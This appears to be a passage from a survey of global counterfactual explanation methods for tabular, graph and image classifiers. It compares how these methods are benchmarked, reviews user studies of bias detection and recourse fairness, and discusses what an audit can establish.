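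Both changes raise the average cost. Without the cap, very large changes to an input count as successes, and with only four distances many people have to go further than they need. Coverage may fall because XGBoost can approve an input at one distance along a direction and reject it further on, so four distances can miss people whom a distance in between would have helped. This can't happen with logistic regression, because an input that crosses the boundary stays across it further along the same direction. For logistic regression on HELOC, the two papers nearly agree, with 100 per cent coverage at a cost of 0.5 in one and 99.9 per cent at 0.66 in the other. This suggests that the restrictions, rather than a faulty implementation, caused most of the difference for XGBoost.

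Results can differ even between two versions of the same paper. In the 2024 preprint, Kavouras and colleagues reported a mean cost of 12.52 for GLOBE-CE on HELOC with XGBoost, with a standard deviation of 32.48. That entry must contain an error, because five non-negative costs with a mean of 12.52 can't have a standard deviation above 28. The final version gives a mean of 32.73 and a standard deviation of 0.48. After this and other corrections to the GLOBE-CE scores, the number of comparisons GLANCE won rose from 39 to 41.

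Researchers who had developed one of the competing methods produced most of these tables, and each team found that its own method did best on the measures it emphasised. GLOBE-CE beat AReS in 2023, then lost to GLANCE, which in turn lost to SOGAR. This can happen without any impropriety, because researchers know how to tune their own method and choose measures that reflect what they designed it to achieve.

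### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Rawal and Lakkaraju compared AReS directly with local methods, and their results show that a comparison can mislead when the methods minimise different costs. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues found a working change for each person at an average cost of 5.41. AReS helped 99.53 per cent of people at a cost of 4.02, which makes shared rules appear to save effort.

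Sharing rules can't have caused this saving. If a shared rule works for someone, a complete local search over the same changes could have found it too, so the lowest-cost local counterfactual never costs more than the shared rule. The local method must have minimised a different cost or chosen from different changes. AReS used the same learned feature costs as the reported results, while the method of Ustun and colleagues normally measures cost by how far a change moves someone relative to other people.

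The local methods were also at a disadvantage with neural networks and tree models. The integer program works only for linear classifiers, so Rawal and Lakkaraju first approximated the other models with linear ones. For the neural network on German Credit, one such version succeeded for only 10 per cent of people, which reflects the quality of the approximation more than that of local counterfactuals. Ley and colleagues also criticise the baselines in that paper as weak.

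A fair test would give every method the same trained models, the same affected inputs and the same rules about which features can change, then evaluate the results on people whose data was not used to build the summary. Chatzis and colleagues kept features such as age, gender and race fixed for SOGAR and for the competing methods that allowed it, so the others could recommend changes that nobody could make.

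The methods should also minimise the same cost that the benchmark reports, with the same upper limit on what counts as a feasible change. If a method can't use that cost, researchers should report this and not treat a high cost as evidence of a poor search. The methods should also have equal time for computing and tuning, because AReS and the Counterfactual Explanation Tree can look much worse under a short time limit.

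A benchmark should vary the number of actions over the same range for every method, from one action in total to one per person. At least one version of the results would need to count each distance along a direction as a separate action, since a limit of four directions is very different from a limit of four actions.

Local counterfactuals could then provide the reference point. Ley and colleagues suggest using the costs of everyone's local counterfactuals as a demanding baseline, without trying to summarise them. If the local search is exact, no summary can have a lower cost for the same people, and the difference is the extra cost of using shared actions instead of individual ones. The lender's two actions cost 100 per cent more than the local counterfactuals, and the best four actions cost 20 per cent more. With an approximate local method such as DiCE, a summary may occasionally have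 a lower cost than the reference, which would mean that the local search had missed a better change.

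## Do summaries help people understand a model and find unequal treatment?

The main argument for global counterfactuals is that a short summary helps an auditor understand a model and notice when it treats groups unequally. Benchmarks don't test this because they score explanations without asking anyone to read them, and few researchers have checked whether counterfactual explanations work for people. Warren and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 100 counterfactual methods, which found that about a fifth had some kind of user test but only about 7 per cent had direct user tests. Few of the tests examined what distinguished one method from another.

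### Unequal decisions and unequal recourse

A model is biased in its decisions if, for example, it rejects women whom it would approve if they were men. It has recourse bias if getting approved is harder for the people it rejects in one group than for those in another. A model can be biased against one group in its decisions and against the other in recourse.

Ley and colleagues built a small decision tree to show this. The tree has two requirements. Meeting the first takes three changes for a woman but only two for a man, who needs a job and property. The second, having healthcare, takes one change for either. The rules are therefore harder on women. But 90 per cent of the rejected women already meet the first requirement and lack only healthcare, while 90 per cent of the rejected men have healthcare and lack the job and property. If the remaining tenth of each group lacks only the other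 requirement, the average costs are:

| | Lack the first requirement | Lack healthcare | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected women | 10%, at a cost of 3 | 90%, at a cost of 1 | 1.2 |
| Rejected men | 90%, at a cost of 2 | 10%, at a cost of 1 | 1.9 |

The tree is biased against women in its decisions and against men in recourse.

A stricter rule can even make a group's recourse look easier. Suppose some of the lender's applicants can only get a loan through savings, and two rejected women with savings of 2 each need 4 more units. The lender then raises the threshold from 6 to 7 for women only. Those two women now need 5 more units each. The lender also now rejects four women with savings of 6, who each need 1 more unit. The average increase that rejected women need falls from 4 to 2.33, although no woman is better off. Recourse measures cover only the people whom the model rejects,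 so an auditor also has to check rejection rates.

### How a summary can invent or hide a bias

Ley and colleagues describe how a summary that leaves people out or reports needlessly high costs can create the appearance of a recourse bias or conceal a real one. The figures in this table are invented:

| Fault in the summary | Lowest possible average cost | Average cost in the summary | False conclusion |
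|---|---|---|---|
| Needlessly high cost for women | men 2, women 2 | men 2, women 4 | bias against women |
| Needlessly high cost for men | men 2, women 4 | men 4, women 4 | no bias |
| Helps only women close to approval | men 3, women 3 | men 3, women 1 | bias against men |
| Helps only women close to approval | men 1, women 3 | men 1, women 1 | no bias |

In the last two rows, half of the women need 1 unit and half need 5, but the summary works only for those who need 1.

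Low coverage is easy to spot if the auditor calculates it separately for each group. A single figure for everyone isn't enough, because if women make up a tenth of the affected inputs and a summary covers all the men but only half of the women, overall coverage is still 95 per cent.

Needlessly high costs are harder to notice, because the auditor has to know how low the costs could be. A method that searches at random may also find a better action for one group than for the other by chance, so Ley and colleagues recommend testing the same random directions on both groups.

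### Can people find a bias that researchers planted?

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on people using bail-decision rules that they wrote with a deliberate racial bias. White defendants had to change one feature, for example by getting a job, while everyone else had to change two, for example by getting a job and property.

In an online study, 21 people saw one of two explanations of these rules after a short tutorial. The first was an AReS summary arranged by race. Rawal and Lakkaraju made the second by averaging local explanations, based on linear approximations of the model, over all the people in each subgroup. Participants answered whether the model was biased against a racial group (yes, no or hard to determine) and described any bias in their own words. Two evaluators judged the descriptions independently, and Rawal and Lakkaraju left out one response on which the evaluators disagreed.

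They later ran similar studies with 36 other people, using a neural network and a logistic regression into which they had introduced racial biases by trial and error. The results were:

| Model | Explanation | Detected a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | AReS | 90% | 70% |
| Rules | averaged local explanations | 20% | 0% |
| Neural network | AReS | 88.9% | 55.6% |
| Neural network | averaged local explanations | 44.4% | 11.1% |
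| Logistic regression | AReS | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Logistic regression | averaged local explanations | 88.9% | 44.4% |

The first study's result is unlikely to be luck, although Warren and colleagues question whether the study was large enough to show anything. Its percentages fit two groups of ten, so nine people detected the bias with AReS and two with the averages. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in only about one in 180 studies if both explanations worked equally well. The follow-up gives weaker evidence. Its percentages fit groups of nine, so the neural network result was eight people against four, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one in eight studies.

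A more serious problem is that the second group saw averages instead of individual cases, such as a few defendants of each race with their local counterfactuals. Rawal and Lakkaraju acknowledge in their appendix that the averaging had produced incorrect and misleading summaries. Eight of the ten people who saw them reasonably answered that it was hard to determine whether the model was biased. The study shows that an accurate summary is more useful than an inaccurate one, but not that a summary is more useful than a set of accurate local counterfactuals.

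The logistic regression result also supports this. A linear approximation of a linear model should be close to exact, so the local explanations were probably accurate in that case. People who saw averages of these explanations detected the bias as often as people who saw AReS, though two fewer described it correctly.

AReS had another advantage in the first study because the biased model was a two-level set of rules, the same form as an AReS summary. AReS reproduced the model perfectly, which an auditor can't expect with a neural network.

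Every model in these studies was biased, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on detection. Participants' descriptions of the bias are better evidence, as the GLOBE-CE user study shows.

Ley and colleagues recruited 24 people who worked with AI and knew something about explanation methods. Half saw AReS explanations of two models, and half saw GLOBE-CE explanations of the same models. The first model was the decision tree with opposite biases, and the second was a support vector machine with a recourse bias against foreign workers. Ley and colleagues excluded seven participants who failed a question that checked whether they understood the concepts, and kept eight people in each group.

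| Model | AReS: reported a bias | AReS: described it correctly | GLOBE-CE: reported a bias | GLOBE-CE: described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 7/8 | 0/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Support vector machine | 1/8 | 0/8 | 5/8 | 4/8 |

For the decision tree, the two groups were equally likely to report a bias, but none of the AReS users identified the right one. The AReS rules showed that the model itself was biased against women. They didn't show what share of people each rule applied to, so readers couldn't tell that most rejected women needed only healthcare. GLOBE-CE's explanation included those shares. An extra column could add them to an AReS summary, so this result is stronger evidence about what a summary should display than about whether directions are better than rules.

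For the support vector machine, the methods differed in their costs: GLOBE-CE came close to the lowest possible costs, which can be calculated exactly for this model, and AReS did not. Seven of the eight AReS users also found the bias hard to describe. With groups this small, the gap between four correct descriptions and none could still be due to chance, since chance alone would produce such a gap in about one study in 13.

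Both groups saw global explanations, so the study can't show whether either is better than local counterfactuals. The seven people who failed the check misunderstood the concepts even though they had a background in machine learning and had just completed a tutorial. Loan officers or applicants would probably find these explanations harder to understand.

### Which summaries do people prefer?

Kavouras and colleagues asked 55 people, mostly doctoral students and machine-learning researchers from six countries, to judge global counterfactuals. In the first part, participants ranked three summaries: GLANCE with three actions, GLOBE-CE with three actions, and GLOBE-CE with its default settings, which produced between 58 and 526 separate actions. A Borda count, which awards more points for a higher rank, gave these totals:

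| Summary | Borda score |
|---|---|
| GLANCE, three actions | 473 |
| GLOBE-CE, default settings | 277 |
| GLOBE-CE, three actions | 241 |

The default version of GLOBE-CE had the highest coverage and the lowest cost, but participants ranked it well below GLANCE. Kavouras and colleagues attribute this to a preference for short lists. Length can't have been the only reason, because the three-action version of GLOBE-CE was as short as GLANCE's summary and came last. Participants apparently accepted some loss of coverage and a higher cost for a much shorter list, but not the large losses that result from limiting GLOBE-CE to three actions.

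In the second part, participants compared pairs of methods without knowing their names. Everyone preferred GLANCE to summaries that covered less than 80 per cent of people. When neither method was better on both coverage and cost, participants chose GLANCE 71.5 per cent of the time. When a competitor was slightly better on both, 74.5 per cent still chose GLANCE because its results varied less between runs. More than half generally put coverage first, and some found cost hard to interpret without knowing what the changes involved.

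These are sensible reasons for a researcher to choose a method, but they matter less to someone reading an explanation. An auditor usually has one summary of one model, and stable scores across five splits of the data don't make that summary any clearer.

Kavouras and colleagues say the study confirms that GLANCE's explanations are more interpretable. But participants reported their preferences, and the published results include no test of whether they could predict the model's decisions or find a bias. People can prefer a short list even when they learn less from it. In Ley and colleagues' study, seven of eight AReS users thought they had found a recourse bias in the decision tree, and all seven described it incorrectly. Asking them how clear the rules seemed might not have revealed these mistakes.

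### Do shared counterfactuals help people predict a model?

The largest of these studies, by Warren and colleagues, did measure understanding. They compared group-wise counterfactuals with separate local ones by testing how well people could predict a classifier's decisions. The classifier used the Adult data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the first of the study's two phases, participants predicted the classifier's output for 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the correct answer with a counterfactual explanation. The 40 people formed eight groups of five similar people, but participants saw all 40 in random order. In the second phase, participants made predictions for 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

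Warren and colleagues analysed the answers of 207 adults, whom they had recruited online and assigned to one of three conditions:

- 68 people saw a separate local counterfactual for each case, with different target values.
- 70 people saw counterfactuals with the same target values for all five members of a group, such as 50 hours of work a week.
- 69 people saw the same group-wise counterfactuals with a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

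Every counterfactual changed exactly two features, and the local and group-wise versions were about equally far from the original inputs. This is a better comparison than the one in the AReS study, because the local explanations were correct and participants saw them individually. The results in the second phase were:

| Measure | Local | Group-wise | Group-wise with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
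| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust in the system | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.84). Participants in the group-wise condition without a hint scored 2.3 percentage points higher than those in the local condition. This is a small effect of about 0.24 standard deviations, or less than one question in 40. Accuracy rose from 79.5 to 82.9 per cent between the phases, the only difference for which Warren and colleagues report an effect size (a partial eta squared of 0.11). The improvement did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.20). The explanations may not have caused any of it, because everyone also received feedback on 40 predictions and there was no group without explanations.

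Warren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that group-wise counterfactuals bring "modest but definite improvements". They base this on a test for a trend from local to group-wise to group-wise with a hint, which was significant for accuracy (p = 0.013) and for the three ratings. The accuracy test uses the 40 questions as its units, not the 207 participants, so it suggests that the pattern was fairly consistent across questions for these participants but gives little evidence about whether other people would show it. Average accuracy also didn't follow the predicted order, because people with the hint did slightly worse than people without it.

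The evidence on satisfaction is also unclear. The paper gives the same test result for satisfaction as for confidence (F = 1.424, p = 0.243), apparently by mistake. The published averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If there is an effect, it probably comes from the hint, because satisfaction was lowest among people who saw group-wise counterfactuals without it.

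The study might have missed a real benefit, because participants started at about 80 per cent correct, which left little room to improve, and because the random order separated similar cases, which made their shared target harder to notice. In the first phase, people tended to do better on groups whose members appeared close together, and this correlation was strongest with the hint (−0.69, compared with −0.43 for local counterfactuals). But the correlation is based on only eight groups of cases, too few to be conclusive, and it also appeared with local counterfactuals, which suggests that seeing similar people together may help whatever the explanation. A test with an unfamiliar task and similar cases in sequence would be more informative and closer to the situation of the dairy farmers who inspired the method.

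### Tools that compare subgroups directly

Some tools calculate how hard it is for each subgroup to change the decision and report the largest differences, so an auditor can find recourse bias without reading rules.

*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* introduces FACTS, a method that divides the population into subgroups with features in common, splits each by a protected feature such as sex, and compares the recourse available to the two sides. It ranks the subgroups by an unfairness score and shows the actions behind each score. In an example with the Adult data, working overtime and moving into an executive or managerial job works for 72 per cent of the men in a subgroup. FACTS finds no recourse for the women in the same subgroup, so the unfairness score is infinite.

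That result should be treated with caution because the score measures the effort needed to help at least 70 per cent of each group, so an action that helped 69 per cent of the women would not count. The men and women compared also each make up less than 2 per cent of the people in the data. When a tool ranks many small subgroups, some will be near the top by chance, so an auditor should check them on new data. FACTS is still useful because it gives the auditor a specific claim to check, whereas a difference between all men and all women would be much harder to trace to particular people and actions.

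*FACEGroup* (2024) also warns that group averages can hide subgroups that are much worse off. It measures how many counterfactuals a subgroup needs, and how far its members must move, for everyone in it to get the wanted decision. In an audit of an XGBoost model with two groups, the subgroups of Black people had the highest values on both measures within each group, but they were also the largest. A large and varied subgroup tends to need more counterfactuals than a small one, even if a typical member faces no greater difficulty. A single outlier may also determine the distance needed to help everyone.

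Chatzis and colleagues used SOGAR to look for gender bias in a classifier trained on the Adult data. The classifier gave the unfavourable prediction to 86.5 per cent of women and 55.1 per cent of men. They report a disparate impact ratio of 0.64, below the common warning threshold of 0.8. But they seem to have divided the rates of unfavourable predictions, while the threshold applies to the ratio of favourable ones. The favourable rates are 13.5 per cent for women and 44.9 per cent for men, which gives a ratio of 0.30 and so a much larger bias than the one reported.

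In a comparison of recourse for women and men, women had the higher invalidity score in 96.4 per cent of the 4,142 summaries on the Pareto front, and the average gap across all the summaries was 0.093. About three quarters of this gap (0.070) came from actions that failed more often for women, and the rest (0.023) came from higher costs. On people whose data SOGAR had not used, women had the higher score in 95.9 per cent of the summaries, and the average gap was 0.081.

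The gap varied with the trade-off between cost and failures, and was widest somewhat above the middle of the invalidity range and narrower at both ends. When a summary's actions rarely failed, they failed less often for women than for men, but women's costs were still higher. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE produce summaries of this kind, so an auditor who used only one of them would probably see a smaller disparity. This is a good reason to examine more than one summary.

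The 4,142 summaries are not independent evidence, however, because they all describe the same classifier and the same people, and neighbouring summaries may share most of their actions. Each summary also uses actions shared between people, and men made up 56 per cent of those with the unwanted prediction. Actions that minimise the total cost and number of failures may therefore suit men better, even if women's local counterfactuals would cost no more. The audit shows that women do worse under these summaries. Comparing the local costs of women and men would show how much of the gap comes from the classifier.

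### What can an audit establish?

The most reliable finding of an audit is a specific difference that others can reproduce. For a given model and set of people, an auditor can run the model on the changed inputs and establish that an action works for most of the men in a subgroup but few of the women. A claim that one group faces higher costs also depends on the cost function, the permitted actions and how well the method searched. Chatzis and colleagues add that an auditor using SOGAR may miss a bias that lies in complex relations between features, or mistake an imbalance in the data for a bias in the classifier.

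Rawal and Lakkaraju similarly warn that AReS can produce actions that don't work, because of poorly chosen weights or its approximate search. These errors may hide a bias, especially against groups with few members in the data, or suggest one that doesn't exist. Their tuning limit allows 15 per cent failures, so a summary could meet it while failing for every member of a group that made up 10 per cent of the affected people.

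Even a correct rule can be hard to interpret. One AReS summary of a neural network for credit decisions contains a rule that unmarried women who don't own a house should marry and own one. None of its rules for men involve marriage. An auditor should investigate this difference, but the rule alone doesn't show how many women it applies to, whether it works for them, or whether buying a house would have been enough.

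Rawal and Lakkaraju advise auditors to use AReS to decide where to look more closely, not to prove unfairness. They recommend running it several times with different settings and candidate rules, and reporting how often each rule works. The GLOBE-CE study suggests also reporting how many people in each group each rule applies to.

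## How does the comparison change for graphs and images?

"Savings +2" means the same thing for D and E because the lender records savings for both. Molecules have no such shared features. A chemist can describe a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, but molecules differ in size and the seventh atom of one has no counterpart in another, so "Remove the bond between atoms 7 and 8" is useless as a shared action. Images have a fixed grid of pixels, but the same pixel may show a lip in one photograph and a wall in the next.

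Some researchers look for a few examples of the wanted class that many inputs could be changed into. Others look for a change that many inputs can share, after converting each input into a list of numbers so that changes can be compared.

### Counting edits to a graph

A graph classifier assigns a class to a whole graph, for instance by predicting whether a molecule causes mutations. Researchers usually measure the size of a change by graph edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into another. An edit adds or removes a node or an edge, or changes a node's label.

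Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2023), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of formaldehyde, which a classifier classifies as mutagenic, and formic acid, which it does not. They turn the first into the second with four edits, removing a bond, adding an oxygen atom and adding two bonds. Relabelling a hydrogen atom as oxygen and attaching a new hydrogen to it takes only three, so the edit distance, the minimum number of edits, is 3. Finding this minimum is NP-hard in general, and researchers often use a neural network to estimate it.

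To compare graphs of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divide the distance by the total number of nodes and edges in both graphs. For formaldehyde and formic acid, this gives 3/16, or about 0.19. The same edit adds less to the result when the graphs are larger. A limit of 0.1 allows about 6 edits between two average-sized molecules in their AIDS dataset, but about 22 between two average-sized graphs in their Proteins dataset.

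### Sharing destinations

Huang and colleagues' method, GCFExplainer, looks for k graphs of the wanted class that lie close to as many affected inputs as possible. For a set C of such graphs and a distance limit θ,

coverage(C) = share of affected inputs G for which some H in C has d(G, H) ≤ θ

and the task is to maximise coverage(C) with exactly k graphs in C. Each candidate graph corresponds to the set of inputs within θ of it, so this is again the NP-hard maximum coverage problem.

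Coverage has a different meaning for graphs than for a list of actions. An action such as "Income +2" can fail to produce the wanted class, but replacing an input with a graph already in that class always succeeds, so validity is 100 per cent by construction. Coverage therefore counts only the inputs within a set distance of a counterfactual graph. Without that limit, a single graph would cover every input, however little it resembled them.

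*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) shows that perfect validity is weak evidence of a good counterfactual in this case. GCFExplainer found a counterfactual for every input in all seven graph-classification datasets, but on the three real ones it needed an average of 17 to 18 edge edits for graphs with only 19 to 25 edges. D4Explainer, a local method, succeeded for 82 to 90 per cent of inputs with 8 to 10 edits. In about three in ten cases, making only some of GCFExplainer's edits would have been enough to change the decision.

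### How GCFExplainer searches

The graphs near the inputs are too numerous to list, so GCFExplainer explores them with a random walk in which each step is one edit. The walk is more likely to move to a graph if the classifier gives it a high probability of being in the wanted class and if it covers many inputs, especially inputs that the current candidates miss. Earlier visits to a graph of the wanted class also make another visit more likely, so the walk settles on a few representatives in each region. At each step, the walk has a one-in-ten chance of jumping back to an input, with a higher chance of choosing one that few candidates cover.

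After a walk of 50,000 steps, GCFExplainer takes the most visited graphs of the wanted class as candidates and repeatedly selects the one that covers the most new inputs. This selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the best coverage possible with the same number of those candidates. The walk has no guarantee, so better graphs may never become candidates.

Huang and colleagues compared the result with summaries that the same greedy selection built from local counterfactuals or from real graphs of the wanted class. NCI1, Mutagenicity and AIDS contain molecules, which the classifier sorts by activity against cancer, by mutagenicity and by activity against HIV. Proteins contains enzymes and other proteins. With ten graphs and θ at 0.1, coverage was:

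| Dataset | Real graphs | RCExplainer (local) | CFF (local) | GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 27.9% |
| Mutagenicity | 29.0% | 32.0% | 30.4% | 37.1% |
| AIDS | 0.4% | 9.0% | 3.4% | 14.7% |
| Proteins | 8.5% | 8.7% | 3.8% | 10.9% |

As with the lender, choosing a summary from local counterfactuals works worse than searching for shared ones. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because both local methods can only remove edges, while GCFExplainer can also add and relabel parts of the graph. Even GCFExplainer's best result leaves out more than 60 per cent of the inputs.

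### What a shared destination leaves the reader to work out

Suppose a classifier rejects any molecule that contains nitrogen (N). Ignoring hydrogen, three rejected molecules are chains of carbon (C) with a nitrogen atom at the end. The best single counterfactual for all three is a chain of four carbons.

| Input | Way to reach C–C–C–C | Edits | Result of replacing N with C | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
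| C–C–N | replace N with C, add a C and a bond | 3 | C–C–C | 1 |
| C–C–C–N | replace N with C | 1 | C–C–C–C | 1 |
| C–C–C–C–N | remove N and its bond | 2 | C–C–C–C–C | 1 |

The shared change, "replace N with C", describes the classifier's rule almost exactly. Reaching the shared destination requires three different changes and twice as many edits in total. A reader who sees only C–C–C–C can't tell whether the prediction depends on the absence of nitrogen or the length of the chain.

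Huang and colleagues' case study has the same difficulty. For four similar molecules that the classifier labelled inactive against HIV, local methods proposed two edits each, but in different places, and each local counterfactual was more than five edits from the other inputs. One graph from GCFExplainer was within four edits of all four molecules. Huang and colleagues read it as a rule for turning ketones and ethers into aldehydes, and point out that some aldehydes block an HIV enzyme. This explanation is more useful than four unrelated deletions. But people with some knowledge of chemistry inferred the rule by comparing the graphs, and four chosen molecules are too few to show that the classifier follows it in general.

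### Sharing the change itself

Fournier and Medya (2025), in *COMRECGC*, object that a single counterfactual graph can require very different changes from different inputs. Their method shares changes instead. A neural network converts each graph G into an embedding z(G), a list of 64 numbers, so that the distance between two embeddings approximates the normalised edit distance. The change from G to a counterfactual H is then the vector

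r = z(H) − z(G)

Two changes count as common if some vector lies within a tolerance Δ of both. They must be similar in length as well as direction, so a common change is more like a fixed action than like one of GLOBE-CE's directions.

Fournier and Medya set the tolerance at 0.02, which doesn't always group changes as a chemist would. If the embedding reproduced the distances exactly, replacing N with C would have a length of 0.1 in the shortest chain above and 0.056 in the longest. These lengths differ by more than twice the tolerance, so the two replacements would not count as common. Conversely, any two changes shorter than 0.02 count as common, even if they are opposites, because the zero vector is within the tolerance of both. In Mutagenicity molecules of average size, this would include changes of one or two edits.

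An input is covered if it has a counterfactual within θ whose change vector lies within Δ of a selected change vector. COMRECGC doesn't test the selected change on each input, so coverage doesn't show whether applying that exact change would produce a counterfactual.

Fournier and Medya define two problems. The first, Finding Common Recourse, is to choose at most R changes with the highest coverage, using any number of counterfactual graphs. This is also NP-hard, but once the possible changes are known, greedy selection has the same guarantee as before.

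The other problem, Finding Counterfactuals, also limits the number of counterfactual graphs to T, which makes greedy selection unreliable. Suppose R is 2 and the graphs chosen so far provide two changes that help one input each. A third change could help two more inputs, but it needs a new graph for each. Adding only one of these graphs doesn't increase the number of inputs helped, but adding both raises it from two to three.

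COMRECGC looks for changes that several inputs share by running five random walks together from different inputs. At each step, one randomly chosen walk leads by moving towards a likely counterfactual. Each of the others makes the edit that brings its total change closest to the leader's, or stays where it is. COMRECGC then clusters the changes that lead to the most visited counterfactuals and greedily selects up to 100 clusters.

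Fournier and Medya used the same four datasets as Huang and colleagues. Because the other methods don't produce common changes, they applied their own clustering to those methods' counterfactuals. Coverage was:

| Limit on counterfactual graphs | Method | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | AIDS | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | GCFExplainer | 21.4% | 20.6% | 14.2% | 32.8% |
| 100,000 | COMRECGC | 42.9% | 51.8% | 34.7% | 46.4% |
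| one per input | Local random walk | 19.0% | 18.2% | 12.9% | 22.1% |
| one per input | GCFExplainer | 14.7% | 11.9% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| one per input | COMRECGC | 33.4% | 46.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% |

Fournier and Medya acknowledge that COMRECGC's lead is unsurprising, since no other method in the comparison was designed for this task. The lead also depends on the classifier. On Mutagenicity with up to 100,000 graphs, it is 31 percentage points for the main network but only 3 to 8 points for three other types of graph network. The tolerance, Δ, matters even more. Doubling it to 0.04 raises COMRECGC's coverage on Mutagenicity from 51.8 to 90.0 per cent, though much of that gain may come from counting less similar changes as the same.

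The costs are hard to interpret. On Mutagenicity, Fournier and Medya report a total cost of 5.63 for COMRECGC and 6.91 for GCFExplainer. Their formula adds up costs over the covered inputs, but there are about a thousand of these, so a total of 5.63 would mean less than one edit per input. The figure makes more sense as the combined length of 100 shared changes, which would average 0.056 each. If so, a change that helps one molecule counts as much as a change that helps hundreds. The cost terms of AReS have the same weakness.

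### Do shared changes cover more than shared destinations?

Fournier and Medya also compare ten shared changes from COMRECGC with ten shared graphs from GCFExplainer. The changes cover slightly less than the graphs on NCI1 (26.1 per cent against 27.9) and slightly more on Mutagenicity (39.4 against 37.1) and AIDS (15.2 against 14.7). The gap is large only on Proteins, where the changes cover 18.0 per cent and the graphs 10.9.

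Even that gap may not be real. The GCFExplainer figures are the ones Huang and colleagues published, which used a distance limit of 0.1. Fournier and Medya say they set the limit to 0.15 for Proteins. Unless they returned to 0.1 for this comparison, COMRECGC could use counterfactuals that were too far away to count for GCFExplainer.

Readability is therefore a stronger reason than coverage for sharing changes. One of COMRECGC's changes removes a nitro group (NO₂) from mutagenic molecules, which a chemist can understand at once. Another removes a nitrogen and a hydrogen atom and adds an oxygen and a carbon atom, which is harder to express as a general rule. To understand either change, the reader has to compare molecules before and after it, because the 64 numbers in the vector don't show which atoms or bonds changed. COMRECGC also doesn't check whether a changed molecule could exist.

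*Global Graph Counterfactual Explanation* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses rules that replace one part of a graph with another. Each rule states the change directly, much as an AReS rule does for a table. *Generating Global Factual and Counterfactual Explainer for Molecule under Domain Constraints* edits whole fragments of molecules under chemical constraints, so that experts can interpret the results.

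The method in *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* falls between a shared destination and a shared change. It overwrites a few numbers in each graph's embedding with shared values, leaves the others alone and decodes the result into a new graph. This is like Group-CF's shared target of 50 working hours, except that the numbers in the embedding have no names. On the AIDS dataset, the method covered 80 per cent of inputs and GCFExplainer 3 per cent, but the changes were about twice as large and the definition of coverage had no distance limit. The method trains the classifier and the explanations together, so it can't explain a classifier already in use.

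### Directions that change a classifier's decision about images

For images, the shared change is usually a direction in the latent space of a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) uses a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes an image in two parts. A list of typically 512 numbers, z, captures most of the content, and a noise component captures small details. Changing z while keeping the noise fixed gives a realistic variation of the same picture.

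They find a direction from a single source image:

1. Add small random changes to the image's z and generate thousands of variations.
2. Record the classifier's score for each variation and how different it looks from the original, as estimated by another network.
3. Train a small "proxy" network to predict both values from z.
4. Use the proxy's gradient to find the direction d that lowers the score fastest without changing the picture's appearance too much.

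To explain any other image, the method generates z + αd for 128 values of α between 0 and 3 and keeps the picture that best balances changing the score with preserving the appearance. As in GLOBE-CE, every image uses the same direction d but has its own distance α. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with black-box classifiers.

The main measure of success is the flip rate, the share of images whose classification changes. A single direction had flip rates of 96.0 to 97.5 per cent for a classifier's decisions about age or smiling on two sets of celebrity photographs. The best rates among local methods with access to the classifier's internals were 97.0 to 99.0 per cent. On chest X-rays, the rate was about 90 per cent for three findings but 75 and 78 per cent for the other two.

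Sharing a direction thus lowers the flip rate only slightly on faces, but it can change more than necessary. On the higher-resolution photographs, the direction for age altered 4.5 facial attributes on average, as judged by another network, compared with 1.5 for one of the local methods.

A high flip rate doesn't show that the change is meaningful either. Sobieski and Biecek used an autoencoder trained only on celebrity faces to change a classifier's prediction from "military uniform" to "pajama", and succeeded for 91 per cent of images. They take this as evidence that the method works on unfamiliar data. But a model trained only on faces is unlikely to produce realistic pyjamas, and the classifier may have responded to distortions that a person would not recognise as clothing.

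### Who decides what a direction means?

Moving images along the age direction changed the skin and mouth area of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek found it hard to name one attribute that changed in every picture, and suggested that the classifier may associate moustaches with age. The same vector can thus produce different visible changes, and its interpretation depends on who compares the pictures.

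The direction also depends on the source image. Directions for age from five source images had nearly the same flip rate (mean 96.4 per cent, standard deviation 0.8) but changed the eyes, skin and chin in different ways. A stable flip rate is again little evidence that the explanation is stable. The differences can be useful to someone who wants several explanations, but an auditor who saw only one direction could easily mistake it for the classifier's whole rule.

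Other methods try to tie the changes to recognisable attributes. *Explaining in Style* (2021) trains an image generator that receives the classifier's output for each picture, then searches for single coordinates that control attributes relevant to the decision. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) starts with local counterfactuals, measures how much each one changes a supplied set of image descriptors, and combines the results into a global explanation. The descriptors give the changes names from the start, but the explanation can't include attributes missing from the set, such as moustaches if no descriptor covers them.

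*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the search for each image's distance with a formula. It first approximates the classifier with a linear one, whose score is w·z. To move an image along a shared component v, it adds

δ = −2 (w·z / w·v) v

which turns the score w·z into −w·z. An image with a score of −3 ends up at +3, which is twice as far as it needs to go to reach the boundary. This is fast, but the calculation guarantees a different decision only from the linear approximation, so one still has to test the new image on the original classifier.

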